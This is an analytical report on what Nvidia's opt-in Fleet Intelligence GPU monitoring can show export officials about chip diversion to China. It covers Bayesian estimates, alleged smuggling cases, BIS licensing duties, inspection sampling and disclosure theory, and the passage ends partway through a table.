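| 2% | 1 | 475 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 5 | 475 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 25 | 475 | 5.0% |
| 80% | 40 | 475 | 7.8% |

If only 2% of diverting operators enrol, learning that an operator has enrolled lowers the official's estimate of the chance of diversion from 5% to 0.2%. If 50% enrol, they do so as often as everyone else, and the official learns nothing from enrolment. Above 50%, enrolment becomes a mild reason for suspicion. The size of the shift depends on h ÷ s, the likelihood ratio in favour of compliance, which is 25 in the 2% case.

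Low enrolment among compliant operators also weakens the evidence. If only 5% of them enrolled (h) and 2% of diverting operators still did (s), the ratio h/s would fall to 2.5, and the chance that an enrolled operator was diverting chips would be about 2%. Coverage of all eligible chips is near 1%, so h may well be low now.

Optional monitoring can't both give perfect reassurance about its members and expose smugglers among them. In the first row of the table, no diverting operator ever enrols, so enrolment clears a company completely, but the system never catches a company that diverts chips. That would weaken Nvidia's claim that the tool helps combat smuggling.

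The answer also depends on what counts as enrolling. In the table, an operator counts as enrolled if it enrols any of its chips. An operator that has sent 400 of its 1,000 chips to China can easily meet that standard by enrolling the other 600. If the official counted only operators that had enrolled every chip they bought, s would fall sharply, since a diverting operator can't easily produce attested reports for chips it no longer has. The official would need sales records to apply the stricter standard.

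Nobody has published an estimate of h or s. The known cases of diversion at least suggest which kinds of smuggler would stay out.

### Which smugglers would stay out

Nvidia's software didn't exist when the best-known schemes began, so what enrolment would have shown in each is partly guesswork. Epoch AI also warned in April 2026 that most of the allegations in its database had not yet been proved in court.

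The largest criminal case concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server manufacturer. US prosecutors accuse them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also say that the buyer, which they call Company-1, had no capacity to store or use that many servers. No court has yet tested these allegations.

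If the allegations are true, Company-1 had few or no working servers on which to install an agent, so enrolment would have shown almost nothing. The most telling fact would have been how few of the 80,000 chips it bought were reporting. Company-1 might have set up and enrolled a few hundred of them to look respectable, but their reports, though accurate, would have revealed nothing about the rest.

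The Hao Global case is much smaller, but the evidence is firmer because Epoch AI's figure of 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China comes from a plea deal. These chips were also on their way to someone else, and there is little reason to think anyone along the route would have enrolled them. Even if someone had, the official would have had no attestation for them, because Fleet Intelligence can't attest Hopper chips such as the H100.

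Much of the smaller trade in restricted chips looks similar. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, which averages out to about the price of eight GPUs each. Kondi also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips through little-known suppliers. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted servers worth $12.2 million, declared as electric components, on their way from one Asian country to another (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)). Officials suspect a breach of export controls. Monitoring software can't send reports from a server while it is packed in a crate.

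The objection is right for all of these. The people moving the chips were buyers or carriers who never ran them, so their enrolment rate would be close to zero.

#### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is different because it did run data centers. It became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after the United States blocked chip sales to companies headquartered in China and four days after a newly formed Singapore company took over its ownership. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, takes these dates from the New York Times in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), and adds that Megaspeed had no customers at the time, no experience running data centers and only $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year. Megaspeed then got a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing. It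 became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, according to Kondi, who cites press reports.

Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips largely because it had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but they may also have been in storage or in transit, or Megaspeed may have sold some of them legally. Epoch AI allows for anything from zero to 50,000 diverted chips in its model. This range matches the worst-case bounds, under which between 63% (the share accounted for) and 100% of the chips are in place.

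Suppose Fleet Intelligence had existed and Megaspeed had enrolled the 86,000 chips that Nvidia later found. All of them could have reported accurately every day from their declared sites. That is nearly as many chips as Nvidia's whole programme covers today, so Megaspeed would have looked like one of the most closely monitored operators in the world. Only a comparison with import records would have revealed the missing 50,000 chips, and Nvidia's visit made the same comparison possible without any software.

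Even the comparison would have required more than Nvidia's sales records. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies that had bought Nvidia chips kept supplying it. McGuire argues that investigators now have to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centers. An official trying to calculate an operator's coverage would have to do the same.

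#### Reasons for a diverting operator to enrol

A company in Megaspeed's position would have had good reason to volunteer, because its business needed a steady supply of chips and certified status presumably helped it get them. Official partner status in Southeast Asia now depends on enrolment, according to Tom's Hardware. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American firm with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to use the tool would help get chips approved, "then, by all means, we're going to do it." There is no reason to doubt his firm's honesty, but a dishonest competitor would want approval just as much and could make the same promise.

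Smugglers have also accepted checks much more intrusive than a software agent. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order, large enough to trigger a compulsory visit from Nvidia's staff, and Epoch AI counts its 2,400 chips among those diverted. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites an investigation by The Information, which found that some smugglers, warned of an inspection, had passed off other machines as the ones they had already sent to China. Attestation would make that deception harder with newer chips, because a substitute can't sign with the missing chip's key, but a smuggler could still enrol only the chips it still had.

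#### How a mixture of smugglers misleads

The two groups can make enrolment look more reassuring than it is. Among 1,000 hypothetical companies that buy controlled chips, 50 divert some. Of those 50, 40 are pass-through companies that never enrol. The other 10 run real cloud businesses, and 8 of them enrol to protect their supply. As before, half of the 950 compliant companies enrol.

The system then contains 475 compliant companies and 8 diverting ones. The chance that an enrolled company diverts chips is 8 in 483, or 1.7%, well below the 5% for all buyers.

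Most of that reduction required no software. If an official checked which buyers had a functioning data center, the 40 pass-through companies would drop out, leaving 10 diverting companies among 960 and lowering the chance that a company is diverting chips to 1.0%. Among the companies that pass this check, those that enrol are slightly more likely than average to be diverting chips, at 1.7%, because 80% of the dishonest ones joined and only 50% of the honest ones did.

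These numbers are invented, and the real proportions could easily be more favourable to Nvidia's tool. But the allegations show that the second group could account for many of the chips. Supermicro and Megaspeed together account for more than 80% of the roughly 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions, and Megaspeed alone for almost a third, if all 50,000 of its missing chips went to China. An official assessing what enrolment shows about an established cloud company should therefore estimate s for companies of that kind, rather than use the near-zero rate for smugglers in general.

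### Whether volunteers comply better in other fields

Environmental law offers some evidence on whether volunteers are more trustworthy. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied companies that had reported their own violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct a violation. They found that companies which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. The results also suggested that regulators were right to have shifted some of their enforcement effort away from these companies.

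That is some evidence that h is well above s, but the comparison is loose. The companies in the study had to admit to breaking the law, which has consequences even when the penalty is reduced, so a company that only wanted to look good had less reason to do it. An operator that enrols 600 chips it knows to be in Malaysia admits nothing and risks very little. A closer equivalent would be an operator that reported to BIS that 40 of its chips were missing. BIS already receives voluntary disclosures of that kind, and they don't depend on monitoring software.

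Toffel and Short also measured improvement after companies came forward. Some of it may have come from the commitment itself, because managers who had promised to look for violations started doing so. Enrolment could have a similar effect on a careless operator that had never kept a proper inventory, because it would have to list its machines and would notice if some stopped reporting. Enrolment is much less likely to change the behaviour of an operator that diverts chips on purpose and chooses which ones to enrol.

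## How exporters and licence holders can use enrolment to show compliance

A company can account for every chip to show that it isn't hiding any. An export licence makes this easier because it limits the number of chips. Suppose an American server maker (the licence holder) gets a licence to send 8,000 Blackwell GPUs to a cloud company in Malaysia (the operator) and ships them all. An official can ask where each of the 8,000 chips is, and enrolment records may show this for most of them. The records help less with the licence holder's other duties, many of which concern people rather than the location of the chips.

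### What a licence holder has to show

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules that BIS enforces, and the terms of its own licence, the server maker has to be able to answer five questions:

1. Destination: did the chips go to the country named on the licence?
2. End user: did the named company receive them, and who ultimately owns it?
3. End use: what does that company do with them, and does it rent them out?
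4. Onward transfer: has anyone sold or moved them since without permission?
5. Records: can the server maker document its answers? The EAR generally require companies to keep export records for five years.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, imposes the licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other high-risk countries. It exempts buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company could therefore receive the same 8,000 chips in Malaysia without a licence.

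The rule also restricts renting chips to Chinese companies, wherever the data center is. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS decides these applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

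*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800 and a B200, a common Blackwell chip, about 36,000, so the threshold is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s.

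For the operator in Malaysia, 330 chips is 4% of the shipment. Under Nvidia's reported 49% cap on partners' Chinese business, the operator could rent 3,900 of its 8,000 chips to Chinese companies, almost 12 times the BIS threshold. Splitting the work between sites might not keep it under the threshold, because the rule adds together data centers that share resources and balance workloads as one system.

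These duties continue after delivery. If, a year later, the operator starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies, it needs a licence then, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already doing so when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

This part of the rule is legally new. BIS had concluded in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster thinks some of what BIS now says about the legality of earlier rentals is contestable, and Nvidia has asked Congress to explicitly authorise the remote access rules in law. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could change.

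A buyer's ownership can determine whether a sale needs a licence, even if the chips are never rented out. BIS requires a licence for advanced chips going to any company outside the United States that has a Chinese parent, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). If an exporter sold GPUs to a Chinese company's German subsidiary without a licence, an accurate location report would show the chips in Germany but would not reveal the violation.

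Location is even weaker evidence of compliance for H200s that BIS has licensed for China. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the recipient to screen its customers rigorously and prevent unauthorised remote access. If an approved buyer in Shanghai passed its chips to a barred company across the city, the chips would still be in the permitted country. Fleet Intelligence also can't attest H200s, so the official would have only the operator's unsigned data to identify the chips.

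### Whether BIS asks for monitoring data

Nvidia says customers can use Fleet Intelligence for BIS audits, but that doesn't commit BIS to accepting the records. According to its summary, the November rule requires exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, but the summary doesn't mention monitoring software. BIS also sets conditions in individual licences and doesn't normally publish them, so some licence holders may already have to supply location data.

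BIS could easily ask for evidence of enrolment in the reports that exporters must file to use the exception for American buyers. BIS has posted instructions for those reports and warned that they may change. Listing each chip's serial number and a recent attestation result would add little work for an exporter whose customer had already enrolled.

Under the Validated End User programme, BIS approves trusted companies to receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* opened the programme to data centres to encourage responsible use of advanced chips. A January 2025 rule then created a type of approval whose holders had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations from August 2026. Enrolment records could show whether a chip had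 moved without notice. BIS has since rescinded most of that rule, so the notice requirement may no longer apply.

Some companies hope that enrolment will help them anyway. Rudometkin, the sales executive, told Martin that his firm would promise to use the tool if that helped get chips approved. He also said that honest customers in Malaysia were facing "an entirely new layer of compliance" after passing background checks. For them, even slightly faster approval would justify installing free software.

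A dishonest company could also promise enrolment, but BIS could make it a condition of the licence. If the operator then failed to enrol, BIS could act on the breach without first proving that any chips had gone to China.

### Building an evidence file

The server maker should start its file with a list of the chips it shipped, because Fleet Intelligence lists only the chips that someone has enrolled. It can take the 8,000 serial numbers from its packing lists and ask Nvidia to confirm which signed device identifier belongs to each. The official can then check for each chip on the list, including those that have never reported. Matching serial numbers also prevents an operator with two licences from presenting the same chips as evidence for both.

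If 7,600 of the 8,000 chips report, coverage of the shipment is 95%, but the server maker also has to say when it measured this and what it counted as reporting. A strict standard counts only chips that passed attestation in the past day. If the server maker instead counts every chip that has reported at any time this year, the total would include a GPU that reported in January and was shipped to China in February.

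The exporter or licence holder then supplies signed reports, perhaps one a month, with the history of each chip. Monthly totals aren't enough because they don't show whether the same chips are missing each time. If 400 chips fail to report each month but they are always different ones, every chip eventually reports, and routine maintenance may explain the gaps. But if the same 400 fail to report every month, there is no evidence that those chips are in Malaysia.

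The server maker should also save the reports as it goes along. Version 1.1 of Fleet Intelligence retains data for one year by default, while the EAR generally require companies to keep records for five. If a company left everything on Nvidia's dashboard, the relevant history could be gone by the time BIS asked about a shipment from four years earlier.

Then the operator has to explain why each of the 400 chips is not reporting, preferably with documents from someone else. For example, it might say that 300 are still in crates, which delivery receipts and warehouse records can support, and that 100 are running in a secure hall with no outside network connection. For those 100, it can supply the agent's offline files, although these are easier to falsify than a live, attested report. If a manufacturer replaces a faulty GPU, the file should link the old serial number to the new one. Otherwise,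 the official will see one chip missing and another that no licence covers.

Explanations are more convincing if the operator recorded them at the time. A maintenance ticket from the day a server went offline is hard to tailor to an investigation that began six months later, but an operator who writes a letter after an official's first question could tailor it to whatever the official already knew.

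#### Identifying the tenants

Monitoring data can't identify the people who use the chips, so this part of the file needs contracts, payment records and ownership checks that trace each customer to its ultimate parent. The November rule covers indirect access too. A Singaporean tenant may be reselling the computing power to a company in Beijing, so the operator's contracts should require tenants to disclose their own customers.

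Enrolment can still help test whether the rental records are complete. The operator could list which tenant had each server on each day, and the official could compare that list with the activity data. If a server ran near full power for all of March but had no recorded tenant, the operator would have to explain who was using it. The operator may have been training its own model, or may have left a customer off the list.

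Once the list is complete, the server maker can add up the computing power that goes to companies with Chinese parents and compare it with the threshold of 12 million TPP. Three such tenants renting 120 B200s each would together use almost 13 million TPP, although none would come close to the threshold alone.

### Inspecting a sample

Documents can be false, so someone from outside should look at some of the hardware. Suppose that 40 of the 300 chips supposedly in crates are actually missing. The inspector doesn't know this, and wants a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If a share m of a group is missing and the inspector checks n chips at random, then:

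chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

The 40 missing chips make up 0.5% of all 8,000 chips, so an inspector choosing from all of them needs about 600 checks. They make up 10% of the 400 silent chips, so about 29 checks are enough within that group. The formula includes cases where the inspector picks the same chip twice. Without repeats, the numbers fall to about 576 and 28.

Enrolment therefore cuts the inspector's work by about 95% only if the 7,600 reports are trustworthy. If the 40 diverted chips were in China but still reporting a Malaysian location that the operator had typed in, they would be among the 7,600, and the inspector could check every silent chip and find nothing wrong.

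The inspector should also check some of the reporting chips, in case their reports are false. If 300 random checks among the 7,600 found no false reports, the inspector could be 95% confident that no more than about 75 were false. Lowering that limit to about 40 with the same confidence would take about 550 checks, almost as many as the inspector would have needed without any monitoring. Monitoring reduces the number of checks only to the extent that the inspector trusts the reports, so the licence holder has good reason to find out how Nvidia determines location.

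If all 29 chips checked are in place, probably fewer than 40 of the 400 silent chips are missing, but 10 or 20 still could be. To have a 95% chance of finding a single missing chip, the inspector would have to check 380 of the 400, so checking them all would be simpler. GPUs often come eight to a server, so the 400 chips might fill only 50 servers, and an inspector could probably count those in a day or two if they were all at one site.

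#### What an inspector can add to the reports

An inspector can also establish where a chip is without relying on Nvidia's weak location data. For example, the inspector could read the serial number of a GPU in Kuala Lumpur, watch the operator run an integrity check on it, and see that chip pass in the service's records.

If an official visits to confirm a chip's location and the chip then passes attestation every day for three months, it has almost certainly not gone to China in the meantime. The official can rely on the visit for the location and on the attested reports for the time since. If the reports stop for two weeks, the official needs another visit, or at least a good explanation.

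BIS could carry out the inspection as an end-use check, or the licence holder could pay an independent auditor. Nvidia's post-shipment visits could help too. Its staff know the hardware and can compare what they find with the company's records, as they did at Megaspeed. But Nvidia wants to keep selling chips to the companies it visits, so an official shouldn't treat it as entirely independent.

The official should ask who chose the machines and how much notice the operator had, since smugglers have used advance warning to set up substitutes. An operator has much less opportunity to do this if the inspector chooses serial numbers on arrival and asks for an integrity check on the spot.

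### Who holds the records

The server maker in this example doesn't run the chips, so it depends on the operator for most of the records in its file. It should secure the right to those records in the sales contract, because the operator will have less reason to cooperate once it has its 8,000 chips.

| Who | What they hold | What they could change or withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The servers, the agent, its Fleet Intelligence account and the rental records | Which chips to enrol, the location it enters for a site, the names of its tenants and which reports to hand over |
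| Nvidia | The service's stored history and its method of determining location | Its method, and any history that the operator doesn't want to share |
| Licence holder | The licence, the packing lists and copies of the operator's reports | Which reports to pass on to BIS |
| Tenants | Their contracts with their own customers | Who is really using the computing power |

Nvidia's signature protects a report from later changes, but the operator can still choose which reports to supply. An auditor can limit this by choosing the date of the report. Suppose 90% of compliant operators, but only 30% of diverting operators, would have at least 95% of their chips reporting on that date. A compliant operator would then be three times as likely as a diverting one to produce a report showing at least 95% coverage (a likelihood ratio of 3).

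Suppose an operator can choose which of its twelve monthly reports to submit. Almost every compliant operator will have at least one good report. So will about 99% of diverting operators, if they have an independent 30% chance of a good report each month. The ratio between these two shares falls to about 1, so the submitted report is almost no evidence of compliance, even though it is genuine and its signature is valid. In reality the months aren't independent, but an operator whose chips left in October can still submit the report from September.

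Giving the auditor direct access solves this, either through a read-only account or through reports that Nvidia sends straight to the auditor on dates the operator doesn't know in advance. The auditor could then see every enrolled chip that stopped reporting, not just the ones the operator chose to mention. But the auditor still couldn't see a chip that had never been enrolled, so the file has to start with the packing lists.

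The serial number, attestation results, location and dates of any gaps would be enough for an auditor checking location. Operators may worry that activity data reveals too much about their customers' work, and they could keep it private unless the auditor had a specific question about use.

### What an exporter legally "knows"

An exporter that collects all this evidence also becomes responsible for what is in it, because some export rules depend on what the exporter knows. The restriction on renting to Chinese companies, for example, depends on whether the exporter has "knowledge" of how the data center will use the chips. Other rules apply whatever the exporter believes, so the server maker needs a licence to ship to its Malaysian customer even if it is certain the customer is honest.

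Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. An exporter therefore can't protect itself just by not asking. BIS's guidance has long warned exporters not to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from giving them information.

Monitoring records can help a careful exporter. If the server maker checked who owned its customer, reviewed the reports every month and followed up each gap, it could show that it had tried to find out the truth. That wouldn't excuse exporting without a required licence, but it would make it much harder to argue that the company had ignored warning signs.

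The same records can count against an exporter that ignores them. Suppose the server maker thinks there is a 5% chance that its customer is diverting chips. Then 400 of the customer's chips stop reporting in the same week, and the customer refuses to explain. If 40% of diverting operators would do that at some point and only 2% of compliant ones would, the chance of diversion rises from 5% to about 51%. The EAR don't set a percentage for "high probability", but a server maker that shipped the customer another 1,000 chips the following month would be taking a serious legal risk.

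According to Morrison Foerster, the new end-use restriction depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. A gap that appears in June doesn't show that the server maker knew about a problem when it shipped the chips in January, but it does affect what the company can do from June onwards. The EAR prohibit companies from servicing goods they know were exported illegally, so even repairing the customer's machines could become a violation.

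Nvidia faces a similar problem on a larger scale, because it holds records on more than 100,000 GPUs. If thousands of a customer's chips stopped reporting, a supplier with daily records would find it harder to say, as Huang did about Megaspeed, that it had not believed the customer was diverting them. Because Nvidia is an American company, US investigators could also demand its records even if the operator in Malaysia refused to cooperate.

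Operators take on some risk too. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports Nvidia's warning that serving Chinese clients could expose its customers to lawsuits under the new rule. An operator that enrols its chips and keeps good rental records creates the evidence that BIS would use against it if it exceeded the threshold. If it expected trouble, it could delete the agent's credentials, but the history would still show the date its chips stopped reporting. Reporting the problem to BIS first would usually be better, since BIS can reduce penalties for companies that disclose their own violations.

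## What can be inferred when an operator does not enrol

Operators can decline to enrol, which is why TechSpot expected the opt-in tool to do little against smuggling. But if nearly all honest companies enrol and one company refuses, the refusal may be evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how many honest companies also stay out.

### Why silence can come to mean bad news

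The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the basic argument in 1981. It concerns sellers who know more than their customers about the quality of their products. If proving quality costs nothing, sellers with good products will prove it, and customers will assume that products without proof are worse.

The argument works in rounds. Suppose five cloud companies have 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of their chips in place. Each company knows its own figure, can prove it for free and wants an official to believe the figure is as high as possible. The official assumes that any silent company has about the average figure for the silent companies.

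1. If all five stay silent, the official assumes 80% for each. The companies with 100% and 90% look better if they prove their figures, so they do.
2. The three silent companies now average 70%, so the company with 80% gains by speaking up.
3. The last two average 65%, so the company with 70% discloses too.
4. Only the company with 60% is still silent, and the official can work out that it has the worst figure.

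Economists call this unravelling. No law forces the companies to disclose, yet the official ends up knowing almost as much as if one did.

Fleet Intelligence meets one of the argument's conditions because Nvidia provides it free. It is weaker as proof, because a company can enrol the chips that are in place and say nothing about the rest. The companies also need a reason to care what the official thinks. If BIS treats a fully enrolled company the same as a silent one, they have no such reason and the first round never starts.

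The official must also draw the right conclusion from silence, and people often don't. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this with a laboratory game (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for higher guesses, so in theory only senders with the lowest number should have stayed silent.

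Senders did reveal good numbers and hold back bad ones, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders seem to have anticipated this. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were right.

An export official rarely finds out later what a company that never enrolled was hiding, so an operator with missing chips might expect to get away with silence. Silence is also harder for the official to interpret than for the receiver in the game. Every sender could reveal the number for free, so silence had no innocent explanation, but some operators can't enrol or have honest reasons not to.

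### When honest companies stay silent too

Company managers often withhold earnings forecasts, even though publishing one would move the share price without changing what the firm later earns. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers an explanation. In its model, which Schaefer (2022) also uses, the manager has private information only some of the time. Investors don't assume the worst when a manager discloses nothing, because they can't tell whether the manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

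The same thing happens if some operators can't enrol. Suppose each of the five cloud companies has a counterpart with the same share of its chips in place but no way to prove it, perhaps because its data center has no internet connection. If all ten are silent, the official assumes that each has 80% of its chips in place, so the companies that can prove 100% and 90% do so. The other eight average just over 76%, so the company that can prove 80% discloses as well.

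Then the process stops. The seven silent companies still average almost 76%, so the company that could prove 70% would look worse if it disclosed. It stays silent, and so does the one with 60%. The official can't tell which five of the seven are unable to disclose and which two are hiding bad news.

Unravelling also stops early if disclosing hurts a company enough. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) calls information proprietary if releasing it could change a firm's future earnings, and explains why managers disclose selectively. If disclosing hurt each of the original five companies as much as looking 12 percentage points worse, the companies with 100% and 90% would eventually disclose. The one with 80% would gain only 10 points over the silent average of 70%, so it would stay silent and look worse than it is.

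More inspections or investigative journalism wouldn't necessarily discourage operators from staying silent. Schaefer studied what happens when a manager's private information may leak. More frequent leaks make bad news harder to hide, but they also make investors think better of a silent firm about which nothing has leaked, so managers have a stronger incentive to withhold information. An operator with missing chips could reason the same way. If inspectors exposed most smugglers, a silent company that they hadn't exposed would look fairly clean.

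### The likelihood ratio of non-enrolment

To put numbers on silence, we need the same three quantities as for enrolment: the share of operators that divert chips (d), and the enrolment rates of compliant operators (h) and diverting ones (s). The likelihood ratio here is in favour of diversion. It compares how often diverting and compliant operators stay out:

likelihood ratio of non-enrolment = (1 − s) ÷ (1 − h)

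Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an operator that hasn't enrolled is diverting chips:

P(diverts, given that it does not enrol) = d(1 − s) ÷ (d(1 − s) + (1 − d)(1 − h))

The table applies this to 1,000 operators, of which 50 (5%) divert chips. Only 2% of those 50 enrol, so 49 do not.

| Enrolment rate of compliant operators (h) | Diverting operators not enrolled | Compliant operators not enrolled | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a non-enrolled operator diverts |
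|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 855 | 1.1 | 5% |
| 50% | 49 | 475 | 2 | 9% |
| 95% | 49 | 48 | 20 | 51% |

The diverting operators behave identically in all three rows, so failure to enrol becomes more suspicious only because fewer honest companies stay out. When 10% of compliant operators enrol, the official learns almost nothing from a company's failure to do so. Even at 50%, an official who suspected every company that hadn't enrolled would suspect 475 honest companies along with 49 dishonest ones. Rudometkin, the sales executive with customers in Malaysia, told Martin he already worries that the new export rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

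If a share h of compliant operators enrol, non-enrolment can be at most 1 ÷ (1 − h) times as common among diverting operators as among compliant ones, even if no diverting operator enrols. For this ratio to reach 10, at least 90% of compliant operators have to enrol. If 1% enrolled, about the same as today's coverage of Nvidia's chips, the ratio could be no higher than about 1.01.

Enrolment becomes informative at a much lower level of uptake among compliant operators than non-enrolment does. If 50% of compliant operators enrol (h) and 2% of diverting operators do (s), a compliant operator is 25 times as likely to enrol as a diverting one, but a diverting operator is only about twice as likely to stay out as a compliant one.

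Low enrolment can also sustain itself, because an honest company has the most to gain from enrolling once nearly all the others have, and little reason to be among the first. When h is 10%, enrolling lowers the official's estimate of the chance that a compliant company diverts chips from about 5% to 1%, which may not justify even a little trouble. When h is 95%, enrolling lowers the estimate from 51% to 0.1%.

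### Innocent reasons for staying out

Most unenrolled chips are probably where they should be, since even Epoch AI's highest figure for smuggled chips is only about a ninth of the unenrolled total. The smuggled proportion could be much higher among chips sold to countries that smugglers favour, but most owners who haven't enrolled must have a reason other than smuggling.

Some data centers are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Trade associations objected to the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification, on the grounds that many data centers are air-gapped. They had an interest in making the bill look impractical, and the passage quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives no count. But CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, also took the problem seriously. It points out that air-gapped sites could instead comply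 through on-site audits or inventories, or through certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips.

If an operator says its servers are isolated from the internet, an official can check whether that fits the operator's business. The claim is plausible for a bank or a defence laboratory. A neocloud that rents GPUs to customers over the internet would find it harder to explain why the same servers can't send Nvidia a few readings, although it might block most outgoing traffic for security.

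Companies whose chips do have a network connection might decline to enrol to keep their work secret. CAIS Action Fund notes that power readings could reveal when a company is training AI models. It argues that a location check would be less intrusive than the monitoring that companies already accept, because a timing check would only have to place a chip within about 50 miles. Fleet Intelligence, however, combines location with the more revealing telemetry. Nvidia says the service will also collect anonymous fault data from all its users to help predict failures. An operator willing to reveal which country its chips are in might still object to sending the other data.

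Other companies might worry about revealing where their chips are. In May 2025, Hoefer, a government relations strategist, warned in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that tracking chips could create a global digital footprint that exposed sensitive locations. Hoefer was writing before Nvidia had announced its software, and gave no example of such exposure.

Distrust of an American supplier is a better-supported reason for not enrolling. China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about backdoors in 2025, and Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials also warned the company against adding tracking features. Nvidia denied having any backdoors. In a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), it argued that they would give hackers a way into a chip.

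A cautious operator can now inspect the agent's code and have the agent write a sample of its output to a local file, but the data still goes to an American company. An approved buyer of H200s in Shanghai might refuse to enrol for fear of displeasing its own government, even if every chip was at its licensed location. Such a buyer's refusal is therefore weak evidence of diversion.

A chip's age also affects what the official can infer. If the software can't run on a chip, its owner could not have enrolled it, so the official should leave it out of the calculation. The software could not run on Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips until version 1.4. Owners of Hopper chips can enrol them, but without attestation they are in a similar position to the twins in the Dye example, who have good news but no convincing way to disclose it.

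Lack of interest is probably the most common reason for not enrolling, though no survey confirms this. The service is still new and operators have to request access, so many may not know or care about it. Those with good engineers may not need it, since TechSpot notes that Nvidia also offers a diagnostic tool that runs locally. The large cloud companies presumably have monitoring systems that suit them better.

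Expense and effort are weaker excuses for not enrolling. Nvidia quotes Lambda, an early customer, as saying that the free software needed minimal setup. Hoefer predicted that location tracking would burden responsible companies with unproven systems and false alarms, but he was criticising a compulsory scheme before this tool existed. A university with 16 GPUs and one overworked administrator might reasonably not get round to installing one small program, but a company with 8,000 GPUs can manage it.

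Finally, a company that has not enrolled its chips may be unable to, because installing the agent takes administrator access to the server. A finance company that leases its GPUs to a data center may lack that access, as may a tenant that rents a virtual machine. The lease or rental contract should show who could have enrolled the chips.

#### What a verified reason is worth

A reason for not enrolling helps the official only if dishonest operators can't use it just as easily. In the last row of the table, 49 diverting and about 48 compliant operators stay out. If 4% of all operators have air-gapped data centers, whether or not they divert chips, that accounts for 38 of the compliant operators that stay out and 2 of the diverting ones.

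If the official can verify which data centers are air-gapped, the chance that one of those 40 operators is diverting chips is 5%, the same as before anyone asked about enrolment, so their silence is no longer evidence against them. Among the other silent operators, 47 are diverting chips and only about 10 are compliant, so the chance that one of them is diverting chips rises from 51% to 83%. If the official accepts the claim of being air-gapped without checking, all 49 diverting operators can make it, and asking does not help identify them.

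### Operators that enrol only some of their chips

Most of the innocent reasons for not enrolling become less plausible when an operator has enrolled some of its chips. The company in Malaysia with 600 of its 1,000 GPUs enrolled knows about the software, can install it and is willing to send data to Nvidia. General distrust of Nvidia is therefore no longer a good explanation for leaving out the other 400, though they may be older, in storage or in a separate hall without a network connection.

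Partial enrolment can be a stronger warning sign than no enrolment. In the earlier example, 10 of the 960 hypothetical companies with functioning data centers divert chips. Eight of the 10 enrol to protect their supply, as do 475 of the 950 compliant companies. A further assumption is that six of the eight diverting companies leave out a large share of their chips, because those chips are gone, while only 20% of the 475 compliant ones do so.

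| What the company enrols | Diverting companies | Compliant companies | Chance that the company diverts |
|---|---|---|---|
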